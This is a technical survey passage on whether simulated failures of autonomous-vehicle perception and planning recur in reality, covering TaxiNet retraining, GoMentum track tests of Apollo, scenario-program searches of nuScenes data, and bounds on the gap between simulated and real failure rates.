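After around 1,200 runs, the sampler had put about 79% of its probability on starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, 16% on starts between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% on starts in the first 200 metres. The other 1,400 metres shared about 1%. The researchers had found the same trouble spots by eye.

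The result is easy to read because it is a list of ranges and probabilities, but it is coarse. Each range is 200 metres wide, and the starting positions from which the original network had steered the aircraft off the runway, about 1,350 to 1,500 metres, span two of them. A reviewer would learn roughly where the system fails but would still need the airport map to find out why.

### Extra failure images that did not help

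The obvious next step was to give the network more images of the scenes it got wrong. Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on random samples, which had a pass rate of 82%, and enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%. They then trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. They tried three sources of extra images:

| Extra images | Met the requirement |
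|---|---|
| General images from the original program | 85% |
| Images from the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Images from the runway crossing (1,350–1,550 m) | 73% |

General images helped the network a little, images from the learned failure distribution made no difference, and images of the crossing made the network considerably worse. The researchers concluded that none of these approaches worked better than generating a larger training set from scratch.

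Too many pictures of the crossing can't alone explain the third network's result, because the network with the 86% pass rate had the same share of images from that area. For the third network, one tenth of the original images came from the stretch between 1,350 and 1,550 metres. Adding 20% more, all from that stretch, raised its share to (10 + 20) / 120, or 25%. The other network drew half of its images from the 400 metres around the crossing, so the same 200-metre stretch supplied 25% of them.

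The two networks therefore had the same share of images from the crossing, but one had a pass rate 13 percentage points higher. The better network was trained from scratch, had extra images from the beginning of the runway, and used an ordinary validation set. Any of these differences might explain the gap, as might chance variation between training runs. The researchers would have needed to repeat the training several times to tell.

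Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, had more success with failure images. They added images from failing starts to the original training data of their own taxiing network, repeating the failure images to balance the data. After retraining, the set of starts from which the plane left the runway was 20% smaller. But on a second runway, the retrained network did worse than the old one from some starts, and it also failed where another runway merges from the right.

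### One runway and one renderer

X-Plane rendered every image used for retraining and testing in the TaxiNet study. A network that has learned to ignore X-Plane's shadows may still be confused by real ones, which can be sharper or fainter. Neither the 86% pass rate nor further runs in the same simulator can reveal this problem. Learned image models don't necessarily avoid it either. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, for example, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained theirs for the taxiing problem on simulated camera images.

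The program also omits many things that vary at a real airport. It describes one aircraft on one runway and has no feature for the date, which determines how high the sun is at a given hour. The researchers could not easily have added a second plane waiting at the crossing, because Scenic's X-Plane library is, according to its documentation, extremely simple, with no way to change the type of aircraft or add other objects.

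The diagnosis may not apply to other networks either. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the plane's shadow had little effect on their network. It failed in all conditions when the plane started too close to the runway's edge, and by day it sometimes mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. From some starting positions it was therefore safer at night, when the marking was hard to see. However, they counted a failure only when the plane was at least 10 metres from the centreline. If a shadow had pushed the plane 3 metres off, their results would not have shown it, but the plane would have failed the test that Fremont and colleagues used.

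## Checking simulated failures on a test track and in recorded driving data

Every failure in the TaxiNet study occurred in the X-Plane simulator, and a simulator can itself cause some failures. A detector may miss a simulated pedestrian because pedestrians are hard to see at dusk, or because the renderer draws them badly. To find out which, engineers can rebuild the scene with a real vehicle or search existing recordings for real scenes that match it. Researchers from the Scenic project have tried both, using a scenario program to describe the scene.

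### A hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California. The car ran Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving software. The team also built a digital twin, a simulated copy of part of the site. They drove around that area with a laser scanner and cameras, turned the scans into a three-dimensional mesh and textured it with tens of thousands of photographs. They then ran Apollo in this copy, using the LGSVL simulator.

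In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The program fixes the starting positions and a walking speed of 1 metre per second. Three parameters vary:

| Parameter | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Delay before the pedestrian sets off | Uniform, 7 to 15 s |
| Distance walked before hesitating | Uniform, 4 to 7 m |
| Length of the hesitation | Uniform, 1 to 3 s |

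The safety requirement is □(d > 2.5), where d is the distance in metres from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. This measure is crude because the car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, while its side is only 0.95 metres away. A pedestrian at 2.4 metres is almost touching the car if they are in front of it, but has more than a metre to spare if they are beside it.

The track equipment limited what the program could describe. The team first wanted the pedestrian to set off when the car came within a certain distance, but the motorised platform carrying the pedestrian dummy had no such trigger. They rewrote the program to start the pedestrian after a delay, counted from when the car started moving, and on the track someone launched the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. With a delay, a car that reaches the junction a second late meets the pedestrian at a different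 point in the crossing, so this change probably made the results more variable.

VerifAI sampled 1,294 tests from the program's distribution, and 2% of them violated the requirement. The team plotted the results and chose seven tests for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three were safe but close to unsafe tests in the plot (M1 to M3), and two were safe and surrounded by other safe tests (S1 and S2). The team left out a second group of unsafe tests, with long start delays, because the equipment could not easily reproduce them.

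### Twenty-three runs on the track

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
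| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the 8 runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation, 5 were also unsafe on the track (62.5%). In one of those 5, the car braked, crept forward several times while the pedestrian dummy paused, and then hit it. Of the 15 runs of tests that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe on the track (93.3%).

Because these samples are very small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 24% to 91% for the first rate and from 68% to 99.8% for the second. Both intervals are still too narrow, because they are calculated as if repeated runs of the same test were independent. If we compare tests instead of runs, F1 and F2 had the highest shares of unsafe runs among the seven. If all seven tests were equally dangerous on the track, these two would rank highest by chance about once in 21 times. So the simulator probably did pick out the more dangerous tests, but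 we can't tell from this study how reliably it does so.

The results are also more useful for judging the failures that the simulator found than the ones it missed. If the two rates held for every test the program can produce, about 1.3% of tests (2% × 62.5%) would be failures that the simulator found, and about 6.5% (98% × 6.7%) would be failures that it missed. The second figure is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs of tests that were safe in simulation, including the one that failed on the track, used tests chosen for being close to unsafe ones. All five runs of S1 and S2 were safe, but five runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

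More runs would have taken a lot of staff time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and calibrate the equipment, and another half-day for about 25 runs.

### How far apart the trajectories were

The team also compared the car's path on the track with its path in simulation. From four track recordings, they worked out the dummy's actual delay, walking distance and hesitation, and simulated each case five times with those values. They then calculated the Skorokhod distance between the track and simulated paths, which allows for differences in both timing and position.

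Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, define this distance using retimings. A retiming r stretches or compresses the timeline of a run without changing the order of events. The distance between runs x and y is the smallest value, over all retimings, of

max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest gap between x(r(t)) and y(t) ).

Suppose two cars drive the same route at 5 metres per second, but one starts a second after the other. While both are moving, they are 5 metres apart. Shifting the late car's timeline by 0.83 seconds reduces the gap to 0.83 metres, so the Skorokhod distance is 0.83. The formula treats one second as equal to one metre unless the user weights them differently, so the result has no single unit.

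| Track run | Track to simulation | Between repeated simulations |
|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 |
| F1, run 1 (the collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 |

(The paper lists no test called S3, so this is presumably run 3 of S1 or M3.)

The Skorokhod distance is useful because of a theorem by Deshmukh and colleagues. If one run satisfies a temporal-logic requirement, then any run less than δ away satisfies a relaxed version of it, with the amount of relaxation depending on δ. An engineer who knew that real runs always stay within δ of simulated ones could therefore conclude that a requirement guaranteed in simulation also holds on the road, in relaxed form.

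At GoMentum, δ was too large for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. If the simulated car stays more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's own position adds no error, the theorem guarantees only that the real distance is more than 2.5 − δ. The smallest measured δ was 5.05, which gives a bound of −2.55 metres, and that holds even if the car hits the pedestrian. To guarantee a real distance of 2.5 metres, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.55 metres away, but none of the seven chosen tests had a simulated distance above 5.95 metres.

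Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulation was good enough to produce similar-looking runs, but not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car. The simulated and real paths differed by only about 1 metre on average over a run, but a safety guarantee depends on the worst moment.

A smaller δ from four recordings would not have been enough either, because a fifth run might differ more. Deshmukh and colleagues look for the largest distance by running an optimiser over many possible inputs. This is practical when both systems are computer models, but not when each run takes 10 to 15 minutes on a track.

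Some of the difference came from known flaws. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't accurately model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start from the exact position recorded on the track, so the team had to move the car a little.

Five simulations of the same test did not give identical runs. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation must come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. A label such as "unsafe in simulation" therefore describes one run. F1 violated the requirement by only 0.27 metres, so a second simulation of it might have been safe. The team suggests favouring tests whose results vary little, since these are more likely to be reproducible on the track.

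### One perception failure in six

The team replayed the track data in a tool that displays what Apollo detects, predicts and plans, and proposed a cause for each of the six unsafe runs:

- **Perception, one run.** Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. This was the collision.
- **Prediction, one run.** Apollo detected the pedestrian but wrongly expected them to walk around the car.
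- **Planning, four runs.** Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking them.

The study mainly provides evidence about planning. It did not test rendered camera images, because Apollo detected obstacles with laser data. The pedestrian was a dummy, although its makers designed it to resemble a person in the sensor data.

The paper gives causes only for the track runs. F1 was unsafe in simulation and in two track runs. One track run failed because of perception and the other because of planning, so at least one had a different cause from the simulated run. An unsafe result in both settings therefore doesn't mean that the simulation predicted the track failure. In the TaxiNet study, researchers isolated the network's errors by replacing its estimates with the true position. The same method would work here. If a simulated test is still unsafe when Apollo receives the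 pedestrian's true position, perception isn't the cause.

### Using a scenario program as a search query

Rebuilding scenes on a test track is too slow for more than a few tests. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching recorded data for matching scenes instead. Public datasets such as nuScenes contain driving recordings with maps and labels that give each object's position, heading and type. If a detector fails on simulated images from a Scenic program, an engineer could retrieve the real images that match the program and run the detector on them.

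The researchers first had to define a match. The simplest definition is that the labelled scene lies in the program's support, but this is too strict in two ways, and they relaxed both:

- **Features.** The query compares only features that appear in both the program and the labels. The nuScenes labels they used don't include the weather, so a program for midnight in heavy rain would also retrieve sunny afternoons.
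- **Objects.** Each object in the program needs its own partner in the recording, but the recording may contain others. A program with two cars can match a street with ten.

Both changes make the search practical, but they also allow it to return scenes that differ from the simulated failure in ways that might matter. If the rain caused the failure, a detector that works on the retrieved images may still fail in rain.

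To check for a match, the algorithm turns the program into logical constraints and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which determines whether any values satisfy all of them. For example, `Range(4, 10)` becomes an unknown number z with 4 ≤ z ≤ 10. The algorithm divides the map into triangles, so "on the road" means inside at least one road triangle.

### One query, step by step

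The following program describes a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the ego, up to a metre to either side, and outside any junction.

```
1  ego = Car on road,
2      facing Range(-15, 15) deg relative to roadDirection
3  other = Car offset by (Range(-1, 1), Range(4, 10)),
4      facing Range(-15, 15) deg relative to roadDirection
5  require not (other in intersection)
```

Suppose a recording comes from a road that runs north, with x from 0 to 7 metres across it and a junction starting at y = 60. The labels are:

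| Object | x (m) | y (m) | Angle to road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with the camera | 5.0 | 40 | 0° |
| Car A | 4.6 | 62 | 1° |
| Car B | 5.5 | 47 | 3° |
| Pedestrian | 8.0 | 50 | – |

The car with the camera is the ego, and the pedestrian has the wrong type, so only A and B can be `other`. The algorithm checks one feature at a time:

1. **Ego's position.** The point (5.0, 40) is on the road, so the algorithm puts these numbers in place of the random position.
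2. **Ego's heading.** The angle of 0° is between −15° and 15°.
3. **Car A as `other`.** The solver needs a between −1 and 1 and b between 4 and 10, with 5.0 + a = 4.6 and 40 + b = 62. The second equation gives b = 22, so there is no solution. The algorithm rejects this pairing.
4. **Car B as `other`.** Now a = 0.5 and b = 7, which are both allowed, and so is the angle of 3°.
5. **The requirement.** Car B is at y = 47, outside the junction. The recording matches.

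Checking one feature at a time keeps each problem small for the solver. The researchers first tried putting the whole program into one formula, but solvers could handle only toy examples. Some features still have to be checked together. For example, if a program places two cars relative to the same random point on the kerb, the solver has to check whether a single point could explain both positions, because the labels don't record that point.

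Without the angles in lines 2 and 4, both cars would have the default heading, exactly along the road, and car B would fail to match by 3 degrees. Real cars are almost never exactly aligned with the road, so a program that works well for generating scenes may match hardly any real ones. The programmer has to add some tolerance to every feature, and the amount affects what the search finds. Kim and colleagues likewise suggest changing the program to allow for noise in the labels.

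### What the theorem guarantees

The paper proves that the algorithm returns "yes" exactly when the labels match the program, provided that the solver is always correct. No solver can guarantee this, because Scenic's geometry involves sines and arctangents, and no algorithm can decide all such problems. dReal, the solver the researchers used, can prove that no solution exists, but its positive results are approximate, so it may count a scene just outside a limit as a match. The theorem also excludes programs that import outside Python libraries and those whose requirements refer to hidden random values, such as the point on the kerb.

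The match depends only on which values a distribution can produce (its support), not on how likely they are. Because a normal distribution has nonzero density everywhere, the algorithm translates it as "true", and any value matches. If a program places a car `Normal(2, 0.1)` metres to the left of another, a car 50 metres to the left also matches, although the program would never produce one in practice. The researchers list queries that take likelihood into account as future work.

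An auditor can use the algorithm to test whether a program includes a particular scene, even when the program is too complicated to check by eye.

### 700 images and three people

The researchers tested the algorithm on 700 nuScenes images from Boston, chosen at random from those with at most four objects. Three people searched the same images by hand for five scenarios, and the researchers counted only the images that all three had picked.

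| Scenario | All three people | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction, facing the ego or crossing its path | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing a junction in front of the ego | 5 | 7 |
| Ego driving against the traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found all 49 images that the three people had agreed on, plus 20 more. The researchers inspected those 20 and judged 12 to be real matches. By that judgment, 61 of the algorithm's 69 results were correct.

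This comparison favours the algorithm somewhat. The study required all three people to agree on an image, so one that two people picked and the algorithm missed would not count against the algorithm. The algorithm wasn't faster than a person. It took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, or at least 68 minutes for all five, while a person needed about an hour. It does save labour, though, and people tend to overlook rare scenes. The three people did not agree on any image of the ego vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road.

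The 8 mistakes came from wrong labels. In one case, the label put a pedestrian in the junction, but the image showed them on the pavement beside it. The algorithm had applied the definition correctly, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in the data.

The search also slows as scenes get more crowded. With k objects in the program and n suitable objects in the recording, there are n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) possible ways to pair them. Four cars in the program can be paired with four in the recording in 24 ways, and with 20 in the recording in 116,280 ways. The algorithm skips many of these by storing which partial pairings have failed, but in the researchers' tests the run time still grew exponentially.

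### From images to video

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to video, because a single image can't show a car changing lanes. The labels now also include what each object is doing at every time step, such as following its lane, changing lanes or standing still. The algorithm turns each behaviour in the program into a state machine, a diagram of possible actions and the conditions for moving between them. It then checks whether the recorded actions follow a possible path through the diagram for a minimum number of consecutive steps.

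In the main example, the ego car follows its lane and changes lanes when its distance to a stopped car falls below a random threshold, `Range(1, 15)` metres. The labels don't include the threshold, so at any distance between 1 and 15 metres the program could produce either action, and the algorithm accepts both.

This makes the lack of probabilities more noticeable. Suppose the ego is 20, 14, 10, 6 and 1.4 metres from the stopped car at five successive steps and never changes lanes. With a new threshold at each step, the chance that it stays in its lane throughout is 13/14 × 9/14 × 5/14 × 0.4/14, or about 0.6%. The algorithm still counts the recording as a match and doesn't distinguish it from a recording of an ordinary lane change.

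The method also covers only behaviours without memory. It doesn't allow a program to store a value in a variable, so it can't handle a driver who picks one threshold at the start and keeps it.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 20 nuScenes videos, five for each of four scenarios, and compared it with two vision-language models from 2024.

| Scenario | Algorithm | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
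| Changing lanes to avoid a stopped car | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Waiting for an oncoming car, then turning left | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Passing a pedestrian in the lane | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Yielding before a right turn | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.60** | **0.45** |

With 20 videos, these averages correspond to 16, 12 and 9 correct answers, and a difference of four videos could easily be due to chance. The comparison was also unequal, because the algorithm worked from labelled positions and actions, while the models had only the pictures and a written description. For an answer to count, the models also had to identify which objects played which role.

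The algorithm's errors again came from the labels. A separate neural network had predicted each object's actions, and its prediction for one car switched from a left turn to a right turn, though the car only turned left. Crowded scenes also remained a problem. A program with eight objects has up to 40,320 possible pairings, and the search exceeded its 10-second limit.

More recent work uses language models to write the queries. *RefAV* (2025) provides 10,000 scenario descriptions in plain English and uses a language model to turn each one into a short program that filters the tracks of moving objects. In *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (2026), a coding agent writes and revises such programs, and a vision-language model checks the matches.

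These systems can work with tracks that a perception system produced, so they don't need human labels. But *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) lists missing detections, wrong headings and swapped identities among the errors in such tracks. This is a serious weakness when checking perception failures, because a pedestrian the detector missed is not in the tracks, so searching them can't find the images an engineer needs.

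### Running a network on the real scenes

In both query studies, Kim and colleagues retrieve the data but don't run a perception network on it to see whether a simulated failure also occurs in reality. Kim's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming*, covers both the track study and the image search and still describes this as an "envisioned" use.

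The 2021 paper describes the remaining step as straightforward, and running the network is easy. *PEM* (2023) ran Apollo's perception module on nuScenes data and compared the output with the labels, but it did not use a scenario program to select scenes.

If a detector works on both of the images that match a rare scenario, its real failure rate there could still be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence). With 50 matching images and no failures, the limit falls to about 6%. The images also must not come from the detector's training data. The failure rate on retrieved images isn't directly comparable with the simulated one, because the scenes the program allows occur with different frequencies in real data. For example, the simulated scenes might mostly show cars 5 metres away, and the real ones cars 9 metres away.

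No published study seems to have taken this step with images retrieved by a Scenic program. The closest work rebuilds scenes or edits photographs. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) used rendered images to test a BMW prototype that answers questions about a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. They took up to six hours to rebuild 53 of the rendered scenes in a real car, with three volunteers and a baby doll. Three independent annotators confirmed that each rendered image and its real counterpart showed the same scene.

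The model was right on both the rendered and real images, or wrong on both, in 89% of cases across 12 features per scene. The results differed most often for luggage on the back seat and for the seat belt when the driver wore a black shirt.

To validate simulated failures, an engineer needs to know what share of them recur on real images, and a high agreement rate doesn't establish that. The 53 pairs give 636 comparisons, of which about 70 disagreed. The agreement rate would still be 89% if the model made 60 errors on the rendered images, none of them recurred on the real ones, and 10 new errors appeared.

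*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) notes that no dataset of real scenes has both the necessary labels and a close enough match to its simulated errors. The researchers instead cut cars out of photographs and pasted one over another, to control how much of the rear car was hidden. The effects of hiding more of the car in real and synthetic images had an average rank correlation of 0.91. The harder cases were therefore largely the same in both, although a rank correlation doesn't show that the error rates were similar.

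*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, followed by a limited set of experiments with a physical vehicle. In the physical experiments, perception got worse in the way the researchers expected from simulation. This supports the general trend more than it supports any particular counterexample.

A network may give the same answer on a simulated scene and its real counterpart while relying on different parts of the image. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared real road images with synthetic versions of the same scenes, using one steering network and two that mark out the road and its lanes. For each image, they looked for a small change that would shift the network's output and recorded where in the image it fell. Agreement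 between the outputs was a poor indicator of whether these regions matched.

A simulated failure and a matching real one could also have different causes. A detector might miss a simulated pedestrian because of a rendering flaw in the road surface, and miss the real one because of a dark coat. The real failure would appear to confirm the simulated one, but retraining the detector on more images from the simulator might not help it detect pedestrians in dark coats.

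## Measuring what the renderer gets wrong

A scenario program can place a grey car 23 metres ahead of the camera at nine in the evening, in light rain. It doesn't specify how the car's paint reflects a street lamp, how light scatters off the wet road, how much noise the camera adds in the dark, or how a raindrop on the lens distorts the picture. The renderer determines all of these, and it builds the car from a limited stock of 3D models. Countless real images fit the same description, because the car may be clean or muddy and the tarmac new or patched, but a renderer produces only one image, or a few if it adds randomness.

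Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, named sensor behaviour, materials and reflections among the ways simulation differs from reality. They also pointed out that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception.

### How much higher the real failure rate can be

As before, P is the program's distribution over scenes. Let Q be the distribution of scenes that the system will meet in reality. For each scene s, let sim(s) be the probability that the system fails on a rendered image of s, and real(s) the probability that it fails on a real image that fits the same description. The simulated failure rate is the average of sim(s) over P, and the real one is the average of real(s) over Q. Adding and subtracting the average of real(s) over P splits the difference into two parts:

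real rate − simulated rate = Σ (Q(s) − P(s)) × real(s) + Σ P(s) × (real(s) − sim(s))

The first sum comes from having the wrong mix of scenes. Because real(s) lies between 0 and 1, this sum can't exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the amount of probability that someone would have to move to turn P into Q. The second sum comes from the rendering, and it can't exceed the average size of the gap between real(s) and sim(s). So the two failure rates differ by at most

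(distance between P and Q) + (average gap per scene).

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses the same two steps to bound the expected cost of a control policy when it runs outside the simulator.

Suppose a detector fails in 2% of simulated scenes, the two scene distributions are 5 percentage points apart, and the average rendering gap is 3 points. The real failure rate could then be as high as 2 + 5 + 3 = 10%. An invented detector shows that this can actually happen:

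| | Share of program's scenes | Share of real scenes | Failures on rendered images | Failures on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Night | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% |

In simulation, the perception system fails in 40% of night scenes, which are 5% of the program's scenes, so these failures make up 2% of the total. In reality, it fails in every night scene, and night scenes are 10% of the total. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from day to night makes the program's distribution match the real one. The rendering gap is 60 percentage points at night and zero by day, which averages 3 points over the program's scenes.

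With gaps this large, a long clean record in simulation is weak evidence of a low real failure rate. The earlier limit of 0.075% after 4,000 clean runs becomes about 8% for the real failure rate, and another 40,000 clean runs would hardly lower it.

For rare failures, the factor k (how many times more likely a scene can be in reality than under P) can give a tighter limit than the distance. In the table, k is 2 and the average of real(s) over P is 5%, so the limit is again 10%. If the average fell to 0.1%, multiplying by k would give a limit of 0.2%, while adding the distance would still give 5.1%.

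Both parts are hard to measure. Two distributions with the same share of night scenes can still differ in where the cars are, so a distance calculated from a few broad categories is only a lower bound on the true one. If the program has no feature for something, such as tyre marks on a runway, its effect is included in real(s) and so counts toward the rendering gap, not the distance between P and Q.

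### Why comparing pixels gives a useless answer

Skipping the scenes and comparing the images directly rarely helps. The rendering term disappears, because the same image always gives the same output. But the remaining term, the distance between the distributions of real and rendered images, is nearly always close to its maximum of 100 points.

Suppose a renderer paints the sky in one exact shade, while in a real camera each sky pixel has a 50% chance of recording that shade because of sensor noise. The chance that 200 sky pixels in a real image all have that shade is 0.5^200, or less than 1 in 10^60. Those 200 pixels therefore separate real images from rendered ones almost perfectly, and the bound on the real failure rate becomes 2 + 100 = 102%, even if the detector ignores the sky.

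The distance is so large because it has to cover every possible system, including an unrealistic one that fails on any image with sensor noise. The engineer has only one system, so it is more useful to run that system on a real image and a synthetic image of the same scene and compare the results. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) does this object by object, using paired real and synthetic rocks in images of lunar terrain.

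One can also compare whole runs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) assigns each run a single numerical cost and assumes that the distributions of this cost in simulation and reality differ by at most α. Under that assumption, its bounds on the failure probability also hold in reality, but the user has to supply α.

Milder measures of image similarity don't give a bound, and they can mislead. Safaei and colleagues compared ten image generators by running the same networks on their output and on real photographs. One generator's images were the furthest from their targets, with an average pixel error of 0.288, against 0.092 for the closest. Yet the drivable road that the network marked on those images overlapped best with the road it marked on the photographs, at 0.58 against 0.38. The targets were themselves renderings, so pixel error measured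 how closely an image resembled a renderer's output rather than a photograph.

### Three detectors on the same Korean streets

A larger paired comparison comes from Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*. They took recorded drives through two urban districts in South Korea and rebuilt them in a simulator that already had a detailed copy of the same roads and buildings. A diffusion model then restyled the rendered frames to look like photographs. The researchers ran three detectors, all trained on real images, on about 6,000 frames in each of the three versions. The scores are mean average precision for cars, buses and trucks:

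| Detector | Real images | Rendered images | Restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors' scores fell by 42% to 53% on the rendered images. Restyling recovered only 15% to 27% of that loss, although it almost closed the gap in image realism as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which fell from 101.3 to 12.7. FID is a common measure that compares two sets of images using features extracted by a standard network.

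Some of the loss comes from differences between the real vehicles and their simulated replacements, rather than from rendering. The researchers replaced each real vehicle with a similar one from the simulator's library and scored all three versions against the boxes from the real recording. In their best reconstruction, the box of a real vehicle and the box of its replacement overlapped by 60% on average in the image, and their corners were 0.57 metres apart. Even a perfect detector would therefore score lower for reporting a car where the simulator had drawn it. Also scoring the rendered images against the simulator's own boxes would have separated this error from the rendering error.

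These scores also don't measure the rendering gap in the bound. To measure that gap, an engineer has to define what counts as a failure and then compare the results scene by scene.

### False alarms and missed failures

A failure on only the simulated image of a pair is a false alarm, and it can lead engineers to retrain a network that had nothing wrong with it. A missed failure, which occurs only on the real image, is more dangerous because it stays hidden until the system is in use.

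Overall failure rates can hide both false alarms, where the detector fails only in the simulated scene, and missed failures, where it fails only in the real one. If a detector fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated scenes and in 20 of the 1,000 matching real ones, the rates are equal, but there might be 20 false alarms and 20 missed failures. The real failure rate minus the simulated rate equals the share of missed failures minus the share of false alarms. The average rendering gap is at most the sum of the two shares, and may be smaller because two real photographs that fit the same description can also give different results. Testing the detector on a second real image of each scene would show how much of the disagreement comes from this variation between photographs.

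Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, surveyed 235 studies, of which 76% proposed ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one type of measurement out of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only the images can't show whether more realistic images would change the result of any test.

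An experiment with a small physical car produced both kinds of error. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built indoor tracks and digital copies of them, and tested two driving systems. One steered directly from camera images, while the other found obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor and planned a path around them. The researchers also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while software inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data.

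| Test | Sensor | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles at a bend | Camera | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles at a bend | Lidar | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At the bend, the simulator raised five false alarms about the camera system and missed four failures of the lidar system. It also missed the camera system's failures in the unfamiliar room, probably because the simulated background didn't change as the real one did. On an easier layout with obstacles on straight stretches, neither system failed.

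To find out why the lidar system had failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then succeeded in all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. So perception had caused the failures, and the simulated lidar data were too clean to reproduce them.

The tests used few runs. If the lidar system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all four failures would still occur in the same setting about 8% of the time. The equivalent chance for the three camera failures in the unfamiliar room is 10%. The five false alarms are firmer evidence, because the chance is under 1%. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every test, but it needs a car, a track and a motion-tracking system, and it runs no faster than real time.

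*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) filters out false alarms using fewer resources. It runs each failing test in three simulators and treats the failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. This removes false alarms caused by one renderer's quirks, but not those caused by flaws that all three share. It can't find failures that simulation missed, because it starts from tests that already failed in simulation.

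Engineers can also use a small set of pairs to correct the failure rate from a large set of simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with prediction-powered inference. The simplest version of the method averages the real result minus the simulated result over the pairs, then adds that average to the simulated failure rate. Suppose 10,000 simulated runs give a failure rate of 2%, and 200 pairs include 8 missed failures, 2 false alarms and 2 failures that occur on both sides. The corrected rate is 2% + (8 − 2)/200 = 5%.

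The standard error of this estimate is about 1.6 points. The 200 real runs alone, 10 of which failed, also give an estimate of 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 10,000 simulated runs therefore added nothing, because the simulator reproduced only 2 of the 10 real failures. If it had reproduced 9 and raised no false alarms, the standard error would have been about half a point. *Sim2Val* (2025), which uses a related method for driving tests, also relies on simulated and real results being correlated.

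### Digital twins

A digital twin's labels are exact for its own images because the simulator sets every object's position. But the twin can misrepresent the real place. At the California test track, paths in the twin and on the track were still at least 5 units apart by the Skorokhod measure.

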